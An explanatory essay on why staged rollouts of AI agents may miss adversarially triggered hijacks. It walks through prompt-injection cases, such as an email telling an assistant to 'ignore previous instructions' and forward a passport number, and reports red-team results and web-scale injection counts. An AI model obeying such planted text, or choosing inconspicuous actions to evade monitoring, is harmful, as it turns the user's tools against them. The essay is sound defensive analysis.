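# Why staged rollouts may fail to catch adversarially triggered agent failures

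## How staged rollouts work and what it means to hijack an agent

In a staged rollout, a company releases a product, or a new version of it, to successively larger groups of users and decides between stages whether to continue. Pre-release tests never fully reproduce live conditions, so some faults appear only in real use, and a fault that reaches one user in a hundred does much less harm than one that reaches everybody at once. Browser makers and large web companies have released software this way for years, and companies that build AI agents now do too. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as clicking, sending email or running code, on a user's behalf.

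Agents read a great deal of text written by strangers, such as web pages and incoming email. A stranger can hide instructions in that text, hoping the agent will carry them out. Suppose a company gives a new agent to a small group of customers, watches for a month, sees nothing alarming and opens the agent to everyone. The company may have learned a lot about crashes and confusing menus, but whether it learned anything about attackers depends on the details of the release and the attack.

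### Canary, beta channel, pilot and general release

Companies use the names of these stages loosely, so it helps to ask who gets the new version, for how long, and what the company compares it with.

| | Who has the new version | How long | What the maker compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | A small slice of live traffic, often random | Minutes to a day or two | Errors, crashes and delays, against the traffic still on the old version |
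| Beta channel | Users who chose to get versions early | Weeks to months | Bug reports and usage data, against what the maker expects of a finished version |
| Pilot | People whom the maker or their employer invited or selected | Weeks to months | Results in the group, against goals set for the wider release |
| General release | Every eligible customer | Open-ended | Current behaviour, against the product's own past |

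Canary releases are named after the caged birds that miners carried underground because toxic gas would kill the birds first. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a typical size of 1% of traffic or less and a duration of a few hours to a day. At that size, engineers can detect a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, but they should not look for subtler changes. *Canary Release* (2014) says the process takes minutes or hours, and that the first users can be a random sample, the company's own employees, or people with a certain profile.

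A beta channel runs longer, and its members know they are in it. For Google's Chrome browser, Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, set each beta to ship three weeks before the stable version that most people use. Chrome also shows how one product can pass through several kinds of stage in a row. The schedule for Chrome 153 had the beta on August 19, 2026, an "early stable" version on August 26 and the stable release on September 8. Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, written when versions came out every four weeks, describes early stable as a build for a small percentage of ordinary users, and has the stable release itself spreading to everyone over one to two weeks. (Chrome also has a channel called Canary. Google's *Chrome browser release channels* describes it as an unfinished future version for testing only, so the word there does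 not mean a slice of live traffic.)

A pilot gives a release to selected participants. Microsoft's *Create a deployment plan*, a guide for administrators who roll out Windows updates inside an organisation, puts the pilot between a preview for technical staff and the broad deployment. The pilot is meant to cover a representative sample of devices and applications, and Microsoft warns that the IT department, lab machines and owners of the newest hardware are usually not representative. AI companies have also piloted agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which works inside the browser.

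A long beta can differ little from a general release. The British government's manual for its digital services, *How the beta phase works*, divides the phase into a private beta for a limited number of invited people and then a public beta for anyone who needs the service. Google Cloud reports that its beta phases last about six months on average, and it uses "general availability", the industry's usual term for general release, only for products open to all customers.

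Microsoft also distinguishes two rules for moving an update from one group to the next. Under a "red button" rule, the administrator assumes that the update is good, and it keeps spreading until someone finds a problem and stops it. Under a "green button" rule, the administrator assumes that the update is bad and holds it in its current group until it has passed every check. Microsoft recommends the red button to organisations that want speed. Because the release widens by default, this rule is sensible only if serious problems produce noticeable signs.

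### Inside a canary evaluation

For most faults in ordinary software, they do. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's workbook on site reliability engineering (the craft of keeping large online services running), works through an example. A new version of a simple web service has a defect that makes it fail 20% of requests. If the engineers release it to everyone at once, a fifth of all requests fail until they can fix it. If they send it 5% of the traffic and leave the other 95% on the old version, the overall error rate is

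$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01,$$

or 1%. The harm shrinks in proportion to the traffic exposed.

An overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary variation, so engineers split the figures by version. The canary shows errors on a fifth of its requests, while the control, Google's word for the traffic that stays on the old version, shows very few. If the gap is too wide, the system pauses the release and rolls it back, or alerts someone to investigate. If the rates are similar, the release expands to more traffic.

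The groups being compared have to run at the same time. Google advises against replacing the old version entirely and comparing before with after, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the numbers. A version released on a Monday might look worse than its predecessor only because people use the service differently at the weekend. The measurements also have to cover only the canary's run. If engineers judge a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, they will blame it for errors that happened before it started.

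Operators also have to choose what to measure. Google advises ranking the candidate metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would perceive, and keeping the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". For the example service, the best two are the response codes, which show whether each request worked, and the time each response takes. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without making the service worse for users. A short list is sensible because every extra metric needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour, and too strict a definition produces false alarms. Google notes that operators may end up ignoring or disabling a canary process that is too noisy.

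There is a similar tradeoff between a canary's size and duration. A canary should handle enough requests, of enough kinds, to represent the full deployment, and a handful of queries is too few for a service whose users ask for very different things. But a team that releases daily cannot run each canary for a week. Google addresses this in stages, first using a small canary to check only for crashes and failed requests, then larger ones for measures that need more data.

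All this concerns whether and how fast the service responds. In budgeting harm, Google treats a version that fails every request as the worst case. In a footnote, it limits this assumption to availability and notes that the analysis "obviously does not cover the impact of incidents, such as a data leak." That limit matters more for an agent than for a service that looks up prices. A rollback stops the failed requests, but it can't retrieve a document that has already gone to a stranger, and the server that sent it may well have recorded a successful request.

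### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, gives an example of such a leak. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each. The assistant fetches the messages and adds their text to its context, the text its underlying language model uses to choose the next step. One message, from an attacker, tells the assistant to ignore all previous instructions and forward the user's passport number to an outside address. If the model treats this line as a command, the assistant uses its email tool to send the number. The attacker only has to get a message into the inbox and needs no access to the user's account or the model.

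An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in content the agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the system. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the indirect kind: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to direct the agent, but the agent may still follow instructions in the source's text.

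Many applications join the developer's instructions and third-party text into a single stretch of natural language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the vulnerability to the lack of a reliable way to keep the two apart. A chatbot with this flaw may give a biased answer, but an agent can also act on what it reads, so the attacker can use whatever tools the user has given it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw publicly, and Microsoft patched it.

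A hijack is a successful injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a usable test for hijacking. Evaluators give an agent a legitimate task, put an attack in data it will encounter while doing the task, and count a hijack if the agent completes the attacker's task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a specified test that end in a hijack.

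A hijacking success rate should be reported for a stated test because it depends on both the agent and the attack. NIST's staff tested agents running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, which had been among the best at resisting known attacks. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST's staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some tasks in a simulated workplace and measuring them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A company that had run only the first test would have badly underestimated how easily its agent could be hijacked.

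### Canary stages for agents

Developers of AI applications have adopted canary releases from web engineering with little change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing changes to the standing instructions that developers give a model, recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to a change for 24–48 hours while monitoring delays, error rates and user feedback, and rolling back immediately if the results get worse.

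For agents, Qi and colleagues lay out a longer sequence in their survey of safety and security research:

1. Replay known failures offline.
2. Run the agent in simulations, including rare and stressful situations.
3. Let it use tools in a sealed environment while a red team, meaning people or programs employed to find its weaknesses, attacks it.
4. Run it in "shadow mode", on real inputs but with its actions blocked.
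5. Release it as a canary, with fast rollback.
6. Keep monitoring it in production.

They set a limit on attack success rate in the simulation and red-team stages. In the canary, they ask for a low rate of anomalies, with triggers such as a spike in rule violations, an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool use. They recommend staged rollouts to catch regressions and shifts in the kind of input an agent receives. In this version of the method, the canary therefore follows a test against attackers and does not replace it.

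The canary release matters more when the earlier stages test little, as is often the case. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites evidence from open-source agent projects that only about 7–8% of tests concern security, performance, resilience and similar properties. It adds that testing resistance to prompt injection requires adversarial inputs, which are hard to construct systematically. A team without such tests may be tempted to rely on the canary release instead.

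*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adapts the canary to agents that propose changes to themselves. It would limit a canary by the agent's permissions and workload as well as by its share of traffic. For an agent that only reads and summarises, splitting the traffic may be enough. For one that can alter records or set off outside processes, the paper suggests that shadow mode or human approval of each action may be better than running live. These measures limit the damage a bad version can do during the stage, but they do not by themselves make an attack more likely to occur then.

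### When a quiet stage is evidence

A stage is quiet if it ends without anyone seeing a hijack. Call an agent vulnerable if attackers could hijack it often enough that its maker, knowing this, would hold back the release. A quiet stage is evidence that the agent is not vulnerable only to the extent that a vulnerable one would probably have produced a visible failure. Write $d$ for that probability. Leaving false alarms aside, and treating an agent that is not vulnerable as certain to give a quiet stage, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

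$$\text{odds of vulnerability after a quiet stage} = (1 - d) \times \text{odds before it}.$$

A stage with no observed failures nearly rules out vulnerability if $d$ is close to 1, but barely changes the odds if $d$ is close to 0, regardless of how many people took part or how satisfied they were with the product.

Before anyone can see a hijack, three things have to happen, so $d$ is a product:

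$$d = p_{\text{arrive}} \times p_{\text{succeed}} \times p_{\text{notice}}$$

- $p_{\text{arrive}}$ is the probability that at least one real attack reaches a vulnerable agent during the stage.
- $p_{\text{succeed}}$ is the probability that at least one attack then ends in a hijack.
- $p_{\text{notice}}$ is the probability that, given a hijack, someone recognises one before the decision to widen the release.

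Each probability is conditional on the previous event having occurred, so the formula does not require the three events to be independent. $d$ can never exceed the smallest of the three probabilities. Excellent monitoring therefore does not help if no attacker targets the agent during a stage, and many attacks add little to $d$ if nobody can recognise a hijack.

For the defect in Google's example, all three are close to 1 after a modest amount of traffic. Ordinary users send the requests that trigger it, a fifth of those requests fail regardless of who sends them, and each failure returns an error code. An attacker, however, can choose whether to send anything during a limited release or wait for a larger audience. The attacker can also rewrite the text until it works, as the jump from 11% to 81% illustrates, or try again. In another of NIST's experiments, on five harmful tasks, the average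 success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

The attacker also influences $p_{\text{notice}}$ by choosing what the agent does once hijacked. Huo and colleagues point out that a traditional program throws an explicit error at the point of failure, whereas an agent can "fail silently", and that many failures show up only in the full record of its steps. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can ask for an action that would look normal even in that record, such as forwarding a message, which an email assistant may do many times a day.

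## Random faults and failures an attacker chooses

Reliability engineers start from the set of all inputs a system could receive. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) describes a fault as a subset of that set. The system fails when it receives an input from the subset, so how often it fails depends on which inputs the subset contains and how often people send them. Engineers describe how often people send each kind of input with an operational profile, a term John Musa popularised in 1993. The profile lists the kinds of input a system receives in use and the probability of each. An email assistant's profile would assign high probabilities to newsletters and meeting requests, and a probability near zero to a message in which a stranger imitates the developer's instructions.

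### An average and its worst term

Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the next input is $x$, and $f(x)$ for the probability that the agent fails on $x$. (A language model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, so $f(x)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.) The failure rate that a company measures in use is an estimate of

$$F = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x).$$

This is the average-case failure rate. Each input counts in proportion to how often it arrives, so an input that nobody sends adds nothing to $F$, however badly the agent handles it. An attacker who knows a bad input $x^*$ can send only that input, which makes the failure rate $f(x^*)$. If $x^*$ is the worst input, this is the worst-case failure rate, $\max_x f(x)$. The worst-case rate is at least $F$, but a low $F$ does not limit how high it can be.

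Suppose an assistant could receive a million different emails, all equally likely. It handles 999,999 of them perfectly, and on the last one it always forwards a private file to the sender. Then

$$F = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1 = 10^{-6}.$$

A pilot with 1,000 users who each receive 20 emails a day for 30 days covers 600,000 emails. If one email in a million triggers a failure at random, the chance that the pilot ends without one is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{600{,}000}$, or about 55%. An attacker who knows which email triggers the failure can cause it by sending that email once.

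Even this example overstates the pilot's chance of catching the failure, because ordinary correspondents don't write the odd strings of text that many attacks use. If the bad email has one chance in a trillion of arriving by accident, the pilot has less than one chance in a million of encountering it, but the attacker still succeeds every time.

Suppose a second assistant fails at random on one email in a thousand, whatever the email contains. Its average failure rate is a thousand times higher than the first assistant's. The same pilot would produce about 600 failures, and the company would be right to pull the product. But an attacker would much rather face the first assistant, because no email works better than any other against the second, and a success takes a thousand tries on average.

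The profile can include attackers. In the analogy Littlewood and colleagues draw, the usage environment of a secure system is the population of attackers and their behaviour, together with normal use. The formula still holds, but a company can no longer assume that one month's result applies to the next. In ordinary use $p$ does not depend on $f$, since people don't send meeting requests because the assistant mishandles them. Attackers look for inputs with a high $f$ and then send those. As they learn, the profile shifts towards the failures, so an unchanged agent can have a far higher failure rate in June than in March.

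### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) made this point about much simpler systems: cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. People kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after their publication, even though a protocol may involve only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham attributed this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. The designer in effect has to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", where a program only has to keep working despite random errors and mistakes. Web engineers designed the canary release to deal with random errors and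 mistakes of this kind.

Random faults and deliberate attacks also need different units of measurement. Reliability statistics usually measure failures against time, as in failures per hour or mean time to failure. Littlewood and colleagues argue that time rarely suits deliberate attacks, because a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. They propose measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, hours, skill and experience. An engineer could then state the mean effort to the next breach, or the probability that the system resists a given amount of effort. A month without a breach might include thousands of hours of attack or none, and the operator usually doesn't know which.

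An attacker may also do much of the work before the system's owner could see anything. Littlewood and colleagues note that an attacker can learn about a system offline, or by practising on a different one. If a company builds its agent on a model that anyone can rent, an attacker can rehearse on a private account for weeks and then send a single email to a pilot user.

To estimate the chance of a breach this year, an owner needs to know how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers will spend over the year. Littlewood and colleagues studied only the first. The second is hard to find out, and they thought resistance to a given effort was more natural to treat as a property of the system. These two quantities correspond to two of the factors in $d$, the probability that a vulnerable agent shows a visible failure during a stage. Attackers' effort over time largely determines $p_{\text{arrive}}$,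 and the agent's resistance to that effort determines $p_{\text{succeed}}$.

The 1993 proposal was presented as tentative, and its weak point is how to measure effort and reward. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed it with two experiments on this problem in *Towards operational measures of computer security*. It is still not obvious how to combine a skilled person's afternoon and $500 of computing into one measure of effort. AI researchers mostly use cruder proxies, such as the number of attempts or the computing power used to train an attacker.

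### Searching for failures that ordinary use misses

Even the crude measures show a very large gap between waiting for a failure and looking for one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured this gap for two kinds of agent that learned by trial and error in simulators, and which long predate today's language-model agents. One kind had to keep a humanoid body on its feet, and the other had to drive a car without hitting the walls. Each run started from a randomly drawn body position or track shape. The team tested five separately trained agents of each kind, and the median humanoid fell once in about 110,000 random runs.

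The team then searched for starting positions that would make the humanoid fall. Earlier versions had fallen more often, so the researchers used records from training to teach a second network to predict which positions were dangerous. They drew a batch of random positions, ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. This took a median of 33 runs. In driving, the search took five runs to find a crash, compared with about 1,000 for random testing.

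Random testing does badly here because finding a rare failure takes so many runs. The chance that $N$ runs contain no failure is $(1-F)^N$, or roughly $e^{-FN}$, so getting it down to 5% takes about $3/F$ runs. For the humanoid, that is about 330,000 runs, more than the team had used to train it. When Uesato and colleagues tried to rank 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the test could not rank those 36 against each other.

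They also tried a less demanding search, which replayed the starting positions from which the agent had fallen during training. It often found a failure in fewer runs than random testing, with a median of 10,000, but on one humanoid none of the old positions caused a fall. The agent had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others. A company that tests a new agent only against last year's attacks could likewise miss the agent's remaining failures.

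The search picked only from positions that random testing could also have drawn, whereas a real attacker can write an email unlike any the agent has received. But the researchers had the agent's whole training history, which an outsider would normally lack.

KataGo, a Go program released in 2019, plays far better than human professionals, and many enthusiasts and professionals practise against it and use it to analyse games. It had been in public use for years when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat it. They could feed positions to KataGo's network and see its output, but they did not use its internal weights. They used less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and their program won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

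The program that beats KataGo plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that such positions rarely occur in human games, but a simple strategy reliably creates them. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

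As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. KataGo had been in public use for three years, longer than almost any beta test, but its users were playing to win or to learn, and neither aim led them to the ring.

Repairs stopped the known attack but failed against new ones. KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon lost almost every game. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired version, still using a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: more training on ring positions, nine alternating rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. The first two largely held against the attacks they had been trained on, but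 newly trained attackers beat all three. The table gives results for the first two, including one from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work. "Search" is the number of positions the defender examined before each move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Defended program | Search | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91%, with a new trick that involves no ring |
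| The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with the same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56%, by a further attacker |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42%, by the last attacker from those rounds |

The defences did make attacks harder. More search lowered a given attacker's win rate, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo impractical. They also acknowledged that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

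More recent work on language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and defending models against each other. The defenders' resistance to direct prompt injection rose almost steadily during training, as measured on tests not used in that training. This is good evidence that the defenders learned something general. But a fixed set of unseen tests is easier to pass than the test Tseng and colleagues set, which involves training a new attacker against the finished defender.

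### Hijacking tests and public competitions

The jump from 11% to 81% in NIST's hijacking tests is the same effect in a language-model agent. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the tests in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. The new attacks were developed in the office workspace but also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the product in which the model runs.

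The experiment with repeated attempts at five harmful tasks, where the success rate rose from 57% to 80%, gives some idea of how $f(x)$ varies. About a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times, which would almost never happen if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. Some attacks almost never work, even when repeated, while others work most of the time.

The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, to downloading and running a malicious script, to a chain of actions that ended with a ransom demand. The script task had a high success rate and serious consequences, since someone who can run a script on a user's computer can then carry out many other attacks. The 57% is an average over tasks the evaluators chose, but an attacker can concentrate on the script task.

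Public competitions let many more people look for $x^*$. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Gray Swan set up 22 models as agents in 44 simulated jobs, gave them tools and rules, and offered $171,800 in prizes for making them break the rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

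The failure rate depends on what is counted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The rate per user session was 12.7%, or 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent and 27.1% for instructions hidden in material it read. The rate per target was 100%, because somebody found an attack that worked for every forbidden behaviour and every model. The last figure is the most relevant for a company that wants to know what a determined attacker can do.

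The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One query broke between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. The attacks were chosen because they had already worked, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a random stranger's first try would succeed. The tools were also simulated, and not every rule violation would cause serious harm.

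A second competition dealt only with hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This competition counted attempts, while the first counted sessions, and in most scenarios attackers also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply, so the drop from the first competition's 27.1% does not measure progress.

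The differences between models are useful to a buyer, but even at a 0.5% success rate, one attempt in 200 works, and sending 200 emails takes little effort. Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attacker can thus develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's. Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

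Newer models have not closed the gap between fixed and tailored attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant that fixed attacks hijacked less than 1% of the time. Attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time when an automated process kept revising them to make the forbidden action look authorised.

### Hard cases

An adversarially triggered failure is one that happens because someone chose an input expecting it to cause that failure. If the input would have arrived even without that expectation, the operational profile already covers it, and the failure counts as random here. The rate of adversarially triggered failures depends on what people know and want, so a measured average is a poor guide to it.

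Suppose a customer pastes an oddly formatted recipe into an agent and gets back part of someone else's file. The customer wanted help with dinner and would have pasted the recipe whether or not the bug existed, so this is a random failure, even though an attacker could exploit the same bug. If the customer posts the recipe on a forum and others paste it to collect files, the failures they cause are adversarially triggered, although the agent hasn't changed. A limited release is useful here because the maker may hear about the bug before an attacker does.

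A prank also meets the definition, which doesn't require malice. Suppose someone adds a line to a personal web page telling AI agents to reply in rhyme, and a visiting agent does so. Nobody is harmed, but the failure still counts because the writer added the line only in the hope that agents would obey it. Pranks are much easier to notice than theft, since the joke works only if someone sees the result. A successful prank during a pilot is a harmless warning that a less visible instruction might work as well.

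Some website owners plant text to drive bots away, and an agent that obeys it has not always failed. If the text says that the site does not allow automated visitors, and the agent leaves and tells its user why, the agent has arguably behaved well. If the text tells the agent to delete its notes, and it does, the owner has hijacked it, even if wanting to keep bots away is understandable. Unlike a targeted attack, such text is on the page for every visitor. This helps the company running a pilot, because pilot users will encounter the text about as often as later users who browse the same sites.

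An agent can delete the wrong folder after a vague request, with no attacker involved. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents' security, calls this an intrinsic failure, meaning one caused by the agent's own limitations when a task is ambiguous or the stakes are high. Ordinary users often make vague requests, so a pilot has a fair chance of finding this failure. But *AgentCanary* classifies the source of a failure separately from the damage, because the same damage can come from several sources. For example, an attacker who learns that an agent deletes things when confused can send it confusing input to cause the same damage.

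Littlewood and colleagues similarly distinguish how a fault gets into a system from what triggers it. A plug-in's developer might deliberately hide code that copies the user's data every time the plug-in runs. The fault is deliberate, but ordinary use triggers it, so a pilot could reveal it. If the code instead runs only when someone enters a secret phrase, ordinary use will almost never trigger it.

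Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the most awkward case, an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent with authority to pay refunds should pay if the statement is true, but if it is false, an agent that pays has been fooled. The email's wording is the same either way, so the $x$ in $f(x)$ has to include the facts around a message as well as its text, and no list of forbidden phrases can pick out the attacks.

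### Rare attacks on a common weakness

A critic might object that these failures are not rare. Skilled attackers hijacked agents 81% of the time in one test and 96.7% in another. The critic would say that the one-in-a-million email is a misleading example, because many inputs can make an agent that weak fail, and any reasonable pilot should run into some of them.

The critic is right about the weakness. Many different texts can hijack a vulnerable agent, and people who set out to write one often succeed. But pilot users don't meet these texts unless somebody puts them where the agent will read them. The exposure rate, the share of sessions in which an agent meets an attack at all, is separate from the attack success rate. If a stage has $n$ sessions, exposure rate $e$ and attack success rate $s$, the expected number of hijacks is

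$$n \times e \times s.$$

The competitions and hijacking tests measure $s$ by setting $e$ to 1, since every session contains an attack. Dziemian and colleagues say that their results do not estimate how often attacks occur in the real world. Littlewood and colleagues make the equivalent point about the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers may judge that system by the probability that it fails when needed. A year without an emergency does not show whether it works.

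Suppose a pilot has 200,000 sessions and one session in a million contains an attack. If half of all attacks succeed, the company should expect 0.1 hijacks, and if attacks arrive independently, the pilot has about a 90% chance of ending without one. If only 1% of attacks succeed, that chance is 99.8%. Seeing no hijacks therefore lowers the odds that the agent fails against half of attacks, rather than 1%, by less than a tenth. If attacks come in campaigns, with many at once and then none for weeks, a pilot with no hijacks is even more likely at the same average attack rate.

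The success rate of attacks can also differ between the pilot and the months after it. Most attacks already on the web during the pilot were not written for the new agent, so they may be closer to the baseline attacks that worked 11% of the time than to the tailored ones that worked 81% of the time.

The critic is right if the pilot includes enough attacks. If one session in a thousand contained an attack, the same pilot would include about 200 of them. An agent that fell for half would be hijacked about 100 times, so observing no hijacks would all but rule out such an agent, provided that someone would have recognised a hijack.

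## How often an attack turns up during a limited release

A pilot that ends without a hijack does put a ceiling on the hijack rate. Suppose the pilot consists of $n$ trials, such as page visits, and every visit has the same independent probability $F$ of ending in a hijack. The chance of no hijacks is then $(1-F)^n$. The ceiling is the value of $F$ that would make a clean pilot only 5% likely:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

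By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on $F$ after 3,000 clean visits is about one in 1,000, because at any higher rate fewer than one in twenty pilots of that size would be clean. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that $F$ stays the same, that later visits resemble the pilot's, and that someone would notice a hijack. Attackers can violate all four assumptions. If attacks come in campaigns, with many in one month and none in the next, a 90-day pilot is closer to three trials than to millions. Three months without a hijack are compatible with a 63% chance of a successful campaign in any later month ($1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$).

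The bound is also the same whether the agent resisted a thousand attacks or met none. The maker needs to know the exposure rate to tell these cases apart, and researchers have recently begun to measure that rate on the web.

### Injections on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample had 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the attack. This left 12,075 injections out of 27,860 matches. They were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and those pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

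The team also measured how often models follow such text by giving 100 of the injections to 13 models, each in four page formats, and asking for a summary of the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 0.2% of runs when they received the server's raw response, and in 3.9% when they received plain text, which lacks the formatting that reveals a hidden instruction. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8%, while closed commercial models followed the instruction in 0.6% of runs across all formats. The 0.2% figure understates the risk, because about a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error, with pages too long for some models to process. The models also had no tools and only one kind of task, so these figures are a rough guide to how agents would behave.

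In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in several Common Crawl snapshots, each containing 2–3 billion pages. Its staff looked for phrases typical of injections, used Gemini to classify their intent, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, notes to help AI systems summarise a page properly, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep agents away. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not see significant use of the stronger data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

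The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year ($1.32^4 \approx 3$), although three months is a short period to project from. Google published the growth rate but not the underlying totals, so only the count by Khodayari and colleagues gives a rate per page. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a report from the same week by the security company Forcepoint, which describes hidden instructions for fraudulent payments.

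### Pages, prompts and websites

Injections can far outnumber the pages that carry them. On one website, Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 injections on 359 pages, all from a single template. The page count is the better guide to a pilot's exposure, because an agent that opens a page encounters all of its injections at once.

Counting hosts is often a better way than counting pages to estimate how many people are writing injections. Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and an operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages by changing one setting. The page count is more informative on platforms where strangers post job adverts or product listings, because each page may have a different author.

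The number of distinct texts is smaller still. The team enlarged its collection to 15,387 injections by querying Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. An agent that ignores the same sentence on 30 pages has shown little about how it would handle a different one. The injections added from Censys and Shodan cannot be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team searched for injections rather than sampling all pages.

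More recent counts use websites as the unit. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million server responses from the September 2026 crawl for the security company Signals Corps. HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with each page and that browsers do not display. Andrews found headers written for AI systems on 7,959 sites, and nearly all of these headers were harmless pointers to another file. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. A later Signals Corps scan of llms.txt files, which sites use to give guidance to AI systems, found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites.

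### A pilot of 4.5 million pages

The following example is illustrative. A company gives a browsing agent to 1,000 users, and the agent reads 50 pages a day for each of them for 90 days:

$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times 90 = 4{,}500{,}000 \text{ pages}.$$

If these pages were a random draw from Common Crawl, about 36 of them would contain an injection. If the agent follows 1% of injections, the company should expect 0.36 hijacks, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-0.36}$, or about 70%. The pilot would probably end without a hijack even though the agent is vulnerable.

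By the rule of three, a pilot of this size with no hijacks puts the hijack rate below about one in 1.5 million pages. If the general release reads 500 million pages a day, there could still be up to about 330 hijacks a day. Under the example's assumptions that one page in 124,000 contains an injection and 1% of injections succeed, there would be about 40 a day.

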